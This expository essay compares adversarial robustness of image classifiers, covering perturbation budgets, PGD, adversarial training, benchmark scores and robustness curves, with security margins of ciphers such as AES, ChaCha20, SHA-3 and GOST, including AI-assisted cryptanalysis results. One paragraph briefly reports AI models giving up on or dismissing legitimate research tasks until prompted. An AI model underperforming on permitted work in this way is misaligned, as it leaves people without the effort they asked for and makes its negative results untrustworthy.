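# Robustness past the stated perturbation budget, compared with security margins in cryptography

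## Perturbation budgets, adversarial training and cipher rounds

Adversarial robustness is a trained model's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most closely in image classifiers, neural networks that assign a label such as "dog" or "truck" to a picture. They usually report it as one number, the classifier's accuracy when an attacker may change each picture by at most a fixed amount. Cryptographers also judge ciphers by attacking them, but they attack deliberately weakened versions as well, to see how far the best known attack is from breaking the full cipher. Robustness benchmarks have no standard counterpart to this practice.

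### Adversarial examples and threat models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine learning system err. This definition could cover almost anything, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

The attacker's goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. A malware author, for example, only wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless. A white-box attacker knows the network and all its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence. They take this rule from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle allows the key to be secret but not the algorithm.

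The attacker's changes need a limit, because an attacker who could change a picture freely could replace the dog with a truck, and "truck" would then be the right answer. Most work therefore allows only small changes. An altered picture x′ counts as an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong and its distance from the original x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. This definition assumes that changes within the budget never alter what the picture shows.

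### Measuring the change

To a computer a picture is a list of numbers. Many of the standard measurements use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each number runs from 0 to 255; papers usually divide by 255, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is then a list of 3,072 small changes, and a norm turns that list into a single size:

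- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one value, max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- ℓ1 is the sum of all the changes, Σ |δᵢ|.

The most common budget, ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, allows each of the image's 3,072 values to change by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, all at once and each in either direction. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. The picture still looks much the same, so researchers use this limit as a rough stand-in for visual similarity.

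Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. If every value moves by the full 8 steps, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 length of about 96. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could use all of it by moving every value by 2.3 steps, or only one value by half the scale.

Robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. There are too many perturbations to check them all. At 8/255, each value has 17 possible settings even counting only whole steps, so a single picture has roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted variants. Researchers run an attack instead. If the attack finds a misclassified variant, the picture is not robust. If it finds none, the picture may be robust or the attack may be poor, but researchers count it as robust either way. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore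 an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Ordinary training computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse, and then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers it. PGD borrows the same machinery, holds the weights fixed and changes the picture in the direction that raises the loss:

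1. Choose a random starting point inside the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Its sign shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: wherever a value has left the budget, or the 0-to-255 scale, set it back to the nearest permitted value.
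5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and look at the label. If it is still correct, the attacker may restart from another random point.

For an ℓ∞ budget, one pass through steps 2 to 4 is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) ),

where θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and Π for the projection. Suppose the red value of 120 starts at 125, the step is 2 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The value goes to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of the full size ε and stops. It works well only if the loss rises in a nearly straight line across the whole budget.

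To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended in many different places but at nearly the same loss, without extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated, much worse points might exist where PGD does not find them. They compared this "first-order" attacker with the polynomially bounded adversary of cryptography. The comparison is loose, because the cryptographic adversary may use any method that runs in polynomial time, while the first-order attacker is limited to a single family of methods.

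### Adversarial training

The same paper gave the defence its standard form. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the pictures as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging perturbation within the budget. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights for which even that perturbation does little harm. E denotes the average over pictures and their labels. For each batch of pictures, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, keeps the correct labels, and makes an ordinary weight update on the perturbed batch. In principle, a small loss for every permitted δ guarantees that no attack within the budget can do much harm. But PGD only approximates the maximum, so in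 practice this training gives evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

The ε in this formula is the training budget. It usually equals the nominal budget, the ε for which researchers later claim robustness or report a benchmark score. The objective does not include perturbations larger than ε, so two networks can have the same training loss at 8/255 even if one fails completely at 9/255 and the other remains largely robust there.

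Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training to reach 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks, and found that robust networks had to be considerably larger than ordinary ones. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) still describe adversarial training as the dominant way to make networks robust, and PGD as the common way to approximate the worst case.

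### The standard benchmark and its best score

When the people who propose a defence also choose and tune the attack, their robustness scores are hard to compare and tend to be too high. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, replaces that choice with a fixed sequence of four attacks that have no settings to adjust. Two are variants of PGD that set their own step size, one looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and one searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

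RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by this test. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) took all 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard's four tracks. Besides CIFAR-10, the tracks use CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and ImageNet, a much larger one with 1,000.

| Dataset | Norm | Nominal budget | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered pictures | Mean robust accuracy |
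|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, Bunzel found that robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. Ordinary networks do far worse under attack, though. The one that RobustBench lists for comparison gets 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right but 0.0% under attack at 8/255, where the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues gets 44.04%.

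A 2024 network by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first on that track, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures. A modified version, MeanSparse, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but RobustBench ranks it second because an attack adapted to the modification lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, still lists the Bartoldson network as the state of the art. Training the network took 300 million artificially generated pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The scaling law its developers fitted levels off at around 90% robust accuracy, and reaching that plateau would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

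Two papers report higher figures that are not on the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack with a different type of network. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last stage of the Bartoldson network and reported 76.4%. Wang measured this with a new attack procedure, which gives the unmodified network 74.1%, slightly above its leaderboard score. Wang's design also obscures the gradients that most attacks depend on. The procedure is designed to compensate for this, but scores for such designs have often been revised down. The best CIFAR-10 score at 8/255, the budget the networks trained for, is thus about 74% on the public list, or about 75% if one accepts the result of Wu and colleagues, so even the best networks fail on about a quarter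 of the pictures.

### Keys, rounds and the cost of an attack

A block cipher turns a block of bits into another block of the same length, and anyone with the key can reverse the process. The key is a string of bits, normally secret, that determines which of a vast number of possible mappings the cipher applies. *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies a widely used block cipher. AES works on 128-bit blocks, and AES-128, the version with the shortest key, uses a 128-bit key.

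AES gets its strength from repeating a short sequence of operations called a round. It arranges the block as a four-by-four array of bytes, and each round substitutes every byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows, mixes the bytes within each column, and combines the result with material derived from the key. AES-128 uses 10 rounds, the last of which omits the column mixing. AES-192 and AES-256 use 12 and 14 rounds. With few rounds, the relation between input and output stays simple enough to leave patterns that an attacker can exploit. More rounds hide these patterns, but they slow the cipher down in proportion, as Aumasson (2019) points out in *Too Much Crypto*, so designers have a reason to limit the number.

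Exhaustive search works against every cipher. It tries each possible key until one fits, which for AES-128 means up to 2¹²⁸ trials. Cryptographers compare other attacks with it and express the work each one takes as a power of two, so adding one to the exponent doubles the work. They call a method an attack if it violates a security assumption with less work than the generic method needs. A procedure that recovered an AES-128 key in 2¹²⁰ encryptions would qualify because it takes 1/256 of the work of exhaustive search, although nobody could ever carry it out. For scale, Aumasson notes that the age of the universe is about 2⁸⁸ nanoseconds, and that at the time he wrote, the world's Bitcoin miners were computing about 2⁷⁴ hash values for each new block. A full description of an attack also includes how much data and memory it needs.

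Cryptanalysts who cannot break a ten-round cipher try five rounds, then six, then seven. The security margin is the difference between the number of rounds in the specification and the highest number they can break. The perturbation budget looks similarly adjustable. Anyone can raise it past 8/255 and plot robust accuracy against ε, though benchmarks seldom do. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that two models' ranking at one ε can reverse at a slightly larger one. There is a sound reason for keeping to the stated budget. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack must stay within the stated threat model to count as breaking a defence, since the defender claimed nothing beyond it. But a real attacker need not stop at 8/255, and the 74% score does not show whether the network would keep most of its robust accuracy at 10/255 or lose nearly all of it.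 Cryptographers routinely measure the corresponding distance for a cipher. How could it be measured for a trained model, and would a large distance mean the same thing?

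## What a security margin is in cryptography

The best known attack on AES-128 reaches 7 of its 10 rounds, so the cipher's security margin is 3 rounds, or 30%. According to Aumasson, designers start with more rounds than they think necessary because they know that failing to break their own cipher proves little, and that one good attack can eliminate it from a standardisation contest. Standards bodies rarely change the number of rounds afterwards, so the margin can only shrink as attacks improve.

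### The margins of AES-128, ChaCha20 and SHA-3

Two other designs are useful for comparison. ChaCha20 is a stream cipher that uses a 256-bit key to generate a long run of random-looking bits, which the sender combines with the message. SHA-3 is a family of hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint called a digest. A hash function has no key to recover, so attackers look for a collision (two messages with the same digest) or for a message that produces a given digest. SHA-3's core, Keccak, has 24 rounds.

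The table covers attacks that recover a key or find a collision. "Practical" means somebody has run the attack, or could run it with existing hardware and data they could plausibly obtain.

| Design | Rounds specified | Rounds reached by any attack | Cost | Margin | Rounds reached by a practical attack | Cost | Practical margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 2⁸⁹ to 2⁹¹ | 3 (30%) | 6 | 2⁴² | 4 (40%) |
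| ChaCha20 | 20 | 7.5 | 2¹⁴⁸ for 7 rounds | 12.5 (63%) | 5 | 2¹⁶ | 15 (75%) |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 6, on a weaker variant | about 2³⁹ | 18 (75%) | 5 | 20 days or less on graphics processors | 19 (79%) |

The seven-round attack complexity for AES-128 comes from *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini, July 2026). *Make AES great again!* (Keller, Bar-On and colleagues, 2018) lists the six-round complexity. *Enhanced Differential-Linear Cryptanalysis of ChaCha Based on Bit Puncturing* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the best attacks so far on 7 and 7.5 rounds of ChaCha, where the extra half means half of the eighth round's operations. The figure of 2¹⁴⁸ is slightly older, from *6 years after too much crypto* (Aumasson, 2025), and the current record is probably lower.

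ChaCha's entry in the practical column could also be 6, because an attack on six rounds takes 2⁵⁷ operations, which a small cluster of graphics processors could manage. But the attack also needs about two exbibytes of the cipher's output, and the attacker has to control the nonces, the values that make each encryption different. No real target would allow that. SHA-3's six-round entry is for an attack on a version of Keccak with a 160-bit digest, which the standard does not include. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reduced that attack's complexity from about 2⁵⁰.

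All these margins depend on what counts as an attack. The biclique attack recovers an AES-128 key from all 10 rounds in about 2¹²⁶ encryptions instead of 2¹²⁸, which by the strict definition leaves AES with no margin. Aumasson argues that the attack would really take more work than exhaustive search, and cryptographers generally leave it out when they count rounds. They also leave out most distinguishers, which are procedures that only tell a cipher apart from a random function. One distinguisher, for an attacker who already knows the key, covers 12 rounds of AES, two more than AES-128 has. Another took 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe, to cover all 18 rounds that Keccak had at the time. Keccak's designers responded by raising the number of rounds to 24. In *Too Much Crypto explained*, Aumasson now calls that attack "pretty dumb" and accepts part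 of the responsibility for SHA-3's large margin.

### Progress that a round count misses

In 2008 the best attack on seven-round ChaCha took 2²⁴⁸ operations. The figure fell to 2²³⁸ in 2016 and to 2¹⁹⁰ in 2024. In March 2025, Sharma, Dey and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2024 attack and estimated that it takes 2¹⁷⁸ operations, about 3,000 times fewer, solely because they counted them more accurately. By November 2025 the best attack took 2¹⁴⁸. Bit puncturing, a method introduced that year, replaces part of the key-recovery calculation with a simpler function whose results closely track the original's, as *Divide-and-Conquer Trail Enumeration Puncturing* (2025) describes.

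Since 2016, the work needed to attack seven rounds of ChaCha20 has fallen by a factor of 2⁹⁰, but nobody has published an attack on eight rounds, so the security margin counted in rounds has barely changed. The seven-round attack isn't practical yet, because it needs about 2¹²⁶ blocks of data as well as 2¹⁴⁸ work. Because the number of rounds broken changes only in whole steps, it can't show how close the next step is. Estimating that requires tracking the work needed to attack a fixed number of rounds.

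### Why a reduced-round attack is not a break

Nobody encrypts anything with seven-round AES. An eavesdropper sees the output of all ten rounds, and undoing the last three requires the key that the attack is meant to find. Even against seven rounds, the attack is impossible to carry out, because it needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. At 16 bytes each, they would take up about 137 billion times Aumasson's estimate of the total capacity of all the hard drives shipped in 2016. In a mailing-list thread titled *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, the cryptographer Jon Callas (2026) wrote that this is "not going to happen."

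Researchers attack short versions anyway, partly because a technique that works on seven rounds might later extend to ten. Anthropic, the AI company where Nasr and Carlini work, gives this reason for its own AES research. Aumasson adds that a reduced-round attack is in effect a negative result. A paper that breaks seven rounds of ten implies that capable people tried to break all ten and failed.

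In a talk on the same subject, Aumasson set out three ways to read the 2²³⁸ attack on seven-round ChaCha. One can call the seven-round version broken, because it falls short of 256-bit security; risky, because the attack might improve; or safe, because the best known attack takes far too much computation to carry out. Aumasson dismisses "broken" as irrelevant to real security and treats the choice between "risky" and "safe" as a judgement about risk. The attack's complexity later fell to 2¹⁴⁸, which supports both of those readings because the attack improved enormously but is still infeasible.

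Aumasson calls the absence of published attacks the worst scenario for a cipher design, even though the cipher's security margin is then formally 100% of its rounds. An outsider can't tell whether experts tried to attack the cipher and failed or never tried. The organisers of two cryptographic contests disqualified some entries partly because too few people had analysed them.

When NIST chose AES in 2000, it warned against relying heavily on any single figure of merit, including the security margin. One finalist, MARS, used two different kinds of round, which made its margin hard to state precisely, and NIST noted that the design's complexity might have hindered its analysis. NIST rated the margins of MARS, Serpent and Twofish as high and Rijndael's as only adequate. Rijndael, which became AES, had a fairly simple structure that may have made it easier to analyse.

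### How many rounds are enough

In 2009 Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who helped design Twofish, proposed that a designer who can break n rounds should use two or three times as many. He suggested 16 rounds for AES-128, 20 for AES-192 and 28 for AES-256. Given today's attacks, AES-128 would need 14 to 21 rounds under this rule, but it has 10. ChaCha20 would need 15 to 23 and passes with 20. SHA-3 would need 12 to 18 and has 24.

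Aumasson would instead cut the number of rounds to 9 for AES-128, 8 for ChaCha and 10 for SHA-3. By his estimate, the shorter versions of ChaCha and SHA-3 would run about two and a half times as fast. He bases his proposals on practical attacks. He argues that a larger exponent adds no security beyond a certain point, because an attack that takes 2²⁰⁰ operations is no more feasible than one that takes 2²⁵⁶. Real intruders exploit software bugs and badly kept keys instead. Measured against the practical attacks in the table, his proposals would leave margins of 33%, 38% and 50%, which are more even than the present 40%, 75% and 79%.

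If all known attacks count, including infeasible ones, ChaCha8, the eight-round version of ChaCha, has a security margin of half a round. Aumasson reports that Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, considers ChaCha8 too risky. Bernstein had already predicted in 2007 that cryptographers would come to see even 128-bit keys as uncomfortably risky. He and Aumasson therefore disagree about how much weight an infeasible attack deserves, and more data on ChaCha may not settle the disagreement.

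Aumasson's 2025 review gives ChaCha8 a passing score because nobody has attacked it. The proposal deserves that score, but the reasoning behind it has held up less well. His 2019 paper expected attacks on modern designs to level off, but the complexity of attacking six rounds fell from about 2¹²⁷ to 2⁵⁷. Programmers have accepted versions with fewer rounds where less is at stake. Go uses ChaCha8 to generate random numbers, and a popular Rust library uses 12 rounds.

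The designers of Keccak chose an intermediate margin for KangarooTwelve, a faster hash function with 12 rounds that is now specified in RFC 9861. They called the margin comfortable because the best collision attacks reached only 6 rounds. KangarooTwelve has twice as many, which matches Schneier's lower multiple. Their related design Kravatte used only 6 or 4 rounds in different places. It aimed at 128-bit security, but cryptanalysts found an attack that needs about 2⁵¹ time and memory and 2⁶⁵ data. Aumasson doubts whether this amounts to a break, but the attack shows how quickly a comfortable margin can disappear when designers cut rounds.

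### Four premises behind the margin

The fact that an attack stops at round 7 says something useful about a ten-round cipher only under certain conditions:

1. Nobody has broken the full version.
2. Each additional round makes the best attack much more expensive.
3. Published attacks advance gradually, so that users have time to react before the full version falls.
4. More rounds also slow down attacks that nobody has invented yet.

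Whether any of this carries over to classifiers is a separate matter. Even for ciphers the premises don't always hold.

A security margin measured in unbroken rounds requires the full version to be unbroken. MISTY1, a block cipher in an international standard, fails this condition because an attack breaks the full cipher in about 2⁷⁰ operations, so it has no such margin. The attack remains impractical only because it also needs the encryption of all 2⁶⁴ possible blocks. AES, ChaCha20 and SHA-3 meet the condition if one sets aside bicliques and distinguishers.

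### How steeply the cost rises

Keller and colleagues measure a cipher's security level by the exponent of the best attack's complexity, so an attack of complexity 2⁴² gives a level of 42 bits. According to cryptographers' folklore, this exponent should itself grow exponentially with the number of rounds in a good cipher. For AES-128 with four to seven rounds, the exponents had been 10, 32, 42 and 99, which didn't fit this pattern because the sixth round added only 10 bits. The researchers then found a better attack on five rounds, which lowered the 32 to 22. The exponents now roughly doubled with each round, so the stronger attack made AES look like a better cipher.

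The doubling did not last, because a 2019 attack brought five rounds down to about 2¹⁷ and the 2026 attack brought seven down to about 2⁹⁰. The exponents for four to seven rounds are now 10, 17, 42 and 90. The work still rises very steeply, by a factor of about 2²⁵ from five rounds to six and about 2⁴⁸ from six to seven. No known attack on eight rounds beats exhaustive search by a meaningful amount. All these figures describe known attacks, so a better attack can only lower them, just as it can only lower a measured robust accuracy.

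In DES, the American standard before AES, the exponent grows only linearly, so each round multiplies the attacker's work by roughly the same factor. This is because differential and linear cryptanalysis, which follow statistical patterns from one round to the next, lose a similar amount of signal at each step. Both methods reached all 16 rounds. Dinur, Dunkelman and Shamir, in *Improved Attacks on Full GOST*, describe the 16 rounds and 56-bit key as deliberately marginal choices. In practice, DES first fell to special-purpose hardware because of its short key, which more rounds would not have lengthened. Three spare rounds add a modest, predictable amount of work in a cipher like DES, while in AES, on the evidence so far, they have been enough to stop every useful attack.

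### Whether attacks advance gradually

The first attack on seven-round AES-128 that was faster than exhaustive search appeared in 2010 and had a complexity of 2¹¹⁶. Later attacks reduced this to 2⁹⁹ in 2013 and about 2⁹⁰ in 2026. An AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found the 2026 improvement. In these sixteen years of gradual progress, no comparable attack has reached an eighth round.

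The attack targets four rounds in the middle of AES. If an attacker encrypts 256 messages that differ in only one byte, those rounds can produce only a small fraction of the conceivable output patterns. The attacker lists the possible patterns in a huge table, then guesses just enough bytes of the key to undo the outer rounds and check whether the result is in the table. The 2013 version required guessing nine bytes. The model found a fingerprint of the pattern that doesn't depend on one of those bytes, which divides the number of guesses by 256. Computing the fingerprint takes a lot of computation, and the first version of the idea brought no improvement. With further shortcuts, the attack became 200 to 800 times as fast as its predecessor.

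Nobody can run an attack that takes 2⁸⁹ steps, so Nasr and Carlini tested it on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key. They also supported part of the argument with a machine-checked proof. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) notes that the model did not choose the problem or publish the result. The two researchers needed nearly a month to check the result.

Other AI-assisted results of 2026 moved faster:

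| Target | Rounds attacked | Best attack before | AI-assisted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEA, a cipher for low-power devices | 13 of 24 | 2⁸⁶ operations | under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | 2⁹⁰ decryptions | practical key recovery |
| Keccak with a 160-bit digest and a half-size state | 6 | none better than generic search, 2⁸⁰ | collision found, 2⁴⁹ |
| AES-128 used as a hash function | 7 of 10 | 2⁵⁶ | collision found on a laptop, 2³² |
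| AEGIS-128L | 4 | statistical test on 2 rounds | statistical test with 65,536 encryptions |

The first two come from Anthropic and the next two from Liu and colleagues, who used several companies' models. Meta announced the last in December, as EconoTimes reported in *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026). The Keccak collision solved a public challenge open since 2011. The AES collision does not help anyone read encrypted messages, because the attacker may choose the starting value, which takes the place of the key.

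AI improved some reduced-round records, but none of these attacks came close to breaking a full cipher. The number of rounds attacked did not change for key recovery on AES-128 or collisions on standard SHA-3. The largest changes were in the amount of computation an attack needed. The attack on 13-round LEA went from infeasible to taking an hour in a single step. A user who had relied on that attack being only theoretical would have lost that protection at once, even though the margin in rounds stayed the same.

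Less studied designs may be more vulnerable. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 cryptanalysis tasks, models found a previously unknown key-recovery attack on the encryption scheme SpoC. Mythos also reduced the expected work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. This took the model 60 hours, after HAWK had withstood two years of expert review. Liu and colleagues argue that many designs have looked secure mainly because few specialists had time to study them. Their thirteen results on Keccak and AES cost less than $1,000 in model use, excluding the computing time for the attacks themselves.

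Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, is calmer and considers it more significant that Mythos found nothing stronger against AES. He expects the established ciphers to remain secure because their designers removed the mathematical structure that an intelligent attacker could exploit, and because people have already explored the main methods thoroughly. The AES attack does not fit this reasoning well because it depends on the algebraic structure of the cipher's substitution table, although the attack gained less than ten bits from that structure.

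A model's failure to find an attack is also weak evidence if the model made little effort. Mythos at first refused to take the AES problem seriously and wrote that there was nothing easy to find. During the Keccak work, a model gave up until a researcher told it, falsely, that somebody had already solved the problem. The lack of an attack on an eighth round of AES is therefore encouraging, but it's weaker evidence than the same result from human experts who took the task seriously.

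### Attacks that ignore the number of rounds

The last premise, that more rounds slow down future attacks, is the hardest to check, and the slide attack is a simple counterexample. Suppose a cipher applies the same round F, with the same key, r times. Let C be the encryption of a message P, and suppose the attacker finds a second message P′ equal to F(P). Encrypting P′ is then the same as running P through r + 1 rounds, so the result, C′, equals F(C) for any r. The attacker now has two input-output pairs for a single round, (P, P′) and (C, C′), and a single round is usually easy to break.

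The attack does not depend on the number of rounds, r, so it works equally well against 10 rounds or 10,000. With 64-bit blocks, about 2³² messages should contain one suitable pair by chance. The remedy is to make the rounds differ, which AES does by mixing different constants into the key material as it derives the round keys.

GOST, a block cipher that Soviet designers developed in the 1970s, is a less artificial case. It has 32 rounds and a 256-bit key, compared with 16 rounds and a 56-bit key for DES. Dinur and colleagues write that these larger parameters seemed to offer an extra margin of security. Until 2011, all published attacks in the standard setting, where the attacker faces a single unknown key, worked only on reduced versions of the cipher, although a 2008 attack reached 30 of the 32 rounds.

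GOST's weakness was the order in which it used the parts of its key. The cipher splits the key into eight words and uses one per round, going through them in order three times and then once in reverse. After round 24, the left and right halves of the block are equal with probability 2⁻³². When they are, the last eight rounds undo the eight before them, so only 16 of the 32 rounds have any effect. In February 2011, Takanori Isobe used this reflection property to attack the full cipher. Breaking the remaining 16 rounds took 2¹⁹² steps, and he had to repeat the work for about 2³² messages, for a total of 2²²⁴ steps.

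Dinur and colleagues then found an attack that needs less computation. For some message blocks P, the first eight rounds return P unchanged. The next two sets of eight rounds use the same keys in the same order, so they also return P. Only the last eight rounds, which use the keys in reverse, change it. The attacker therefore has to solve only an eight-round problem, which takes 2¹²⁸ operations for each candidate block. Trying all 2⁶⁴ possible blocks takes 2¹⁹² operations in total.

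Neither attack is feasible, and Aumasson still counts GOST as unbroken in practice, but that is because of its 256-bit key. If the designers had repeated the eight-word cycle thirty times instead of three, P would still have come back unchanged every time, and the second attack would have needed the same number of trial encryptions. A less regular key order would have blocked that attack without adding rounds.

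## Accuracy as a function of the perturbation budget

Cryptographers measure a security margin by weakening the cipher one round at a time. With a trained classifier, it is easier to keep the network fixed, strengthen the attacker by raising the perturbation budget ε in steps, and measure robust accuracy at each value. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the network's robustness curve.

For each test picture x there is a smallest perturbation that makes the classifier get the picture wrong. Call its size r(x), in whatever norm the threat model uses, and set r(x) = 0 for pictures that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The robustness curve ρ(ε) is the share of pictures whose smallest successful perturbation exceeds ε:

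ρ(ε) = (number of test pictures with r(x) > ε) ÷ (number of test pictures).

Worst-case accuracy under perturbations of size up to ε is ordinary accuracy at ε = 0, and at the nominal budget it is the score that benchmarks report. It can only fall or stay level as ε grows, because every perturbation that fits within 8/255 also fits within 9/255. A model's headroom is the accuracy it keeps at budgets larger than the nominal one.

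### Two models with the same score

Suppose somebody tests two models on ten pictures and finds these smallest perturbations, in units of 1/255:

- Model A: 0, 2, 5, 7, 9, 9, 10, 12, 18, 25
- Model B: 0, 0, 3, 6, 11, 15, 19, 22, 26, 30

To get robust accuracy at 8/255, count the entries above 8. There are six in each list, so both models score 60%. Counting at other budgets gives the two curves:

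| ε (in 1/255) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

A benchmark at the nominal budget of 8/255 would rank A and B equal, and anyone using ordinary accuracy as a tie-breaker would choose A. But three of A's pictures fail at 9/255 or 10/255, so increasing the budget by a quarter halves A's robust accuracy and leaves B's unchanged. At 16/255, twice the nominal budget, A is down to 20% and B still has 40%.

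### Finding the smallest perturbation

A minimum-norm attack searches for r(x) directly. Scionis and colleagues built one by modifying projected gradient descent. Their attack uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the nearest wrong label and sets its first budget to that distance. After each step it checks the label. If the network mislabels the perturbed picture, the attack shrinks the budget towards the size of that perturbation, and otherwise it enlarges the budget. It keeps the smallest successful perturbation. One run per picture yields the entire curve, since the researcher can sort the distances and count how many exceed each budget.

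Each run of a fixed-budget attack such as PGD shows only whether the attack succeeds at one ε, so testing every budget separately takes ten runs per picture for a ten-point curve. Binary search on each picture takes fewer. For a picture with r(x) = 12/255, the attack succeeds at 16/255, fails at 8/255, succeeds at 12/255, and fails at 10/255 and 11/255, so five runs locate the threshold to the nearest 1/255. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) used this method to compute the curves for fixed-budget attacks in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. For minimum-norm attacks, they counted the pictures whose adversarial perturbations fell within each budget. Binary search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget would also succeed at every larger one, which real attacks don't always do, though a perfect attack would.

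Like a single robust accuracy score, a curve measured by either method is an upper bound, because the attack may miss a smaller perturbation that fools the model. Suppose the smallest such perturbation for one picture is 7/255, but a weak attack on model A finds nothing smaller than 11/255. That picture would count as robust at 8/255, and A would score 70% instead of 60%. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each picture brings the curve closer to the true one.

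A weak attack can make a network look far more robust than it is. Dong and colleagues tested a network whose defense adds random noise to its calculations. An attack that estimated gradients from the network's outputs put the median smallest perturbation needed to cause a misclassification at 0.293, or about 75/255. An attack that used the gradients themselves put it at 0.018, or less than 5/255. The first result alone would have suggested that the network withstood larger perturbations than any classifier in the study did.

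A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation up to some size c(x) changes a correct label. Since c(x) is at most r(x), counting the pictures with c(x) above ε gives a lower bound on the accuracy curve. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but in 2019 most proof methods worked only on networks designed for them, and the estimated robustness of the best unproven defences was often orders of magnitude better. The proofs also cover only the pictures that were checked. A certificate for 1,000 test pictures guarantees nothing about the next one, which makes it weaker than a proof about a cryptographic algorithm. Nearly all published figures for large budgets come from attacks, not certificates.

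### Checks on a measured curve

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the curve partly because it exposes broken attacks. Attack success cannot fall as ε grows, because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation. If measured accuracy is 50% at 8/255 and 55% at 10/255, the attack at the larger budget missed perturbations that it had found at the smaller one. This check is informative only for fixed-budget attacks. A minimum-norm attack finds one distance per input, and the number of distances above ε cannot increase as ε grows, so its curve always passes.

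Accuracy must also fall to zero as the budget grows. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and the classifier can do no better than guess. With no limit, the attacker can swap in a picture of something else. A curve that levels off at 20% therefore points to a fault in the attack, and Carlini and colleagues advise increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every picture.

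Some robustness claims cannot be true even at budgets well below that point. In the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so no classifier can have a median r(x) of 9 or more.

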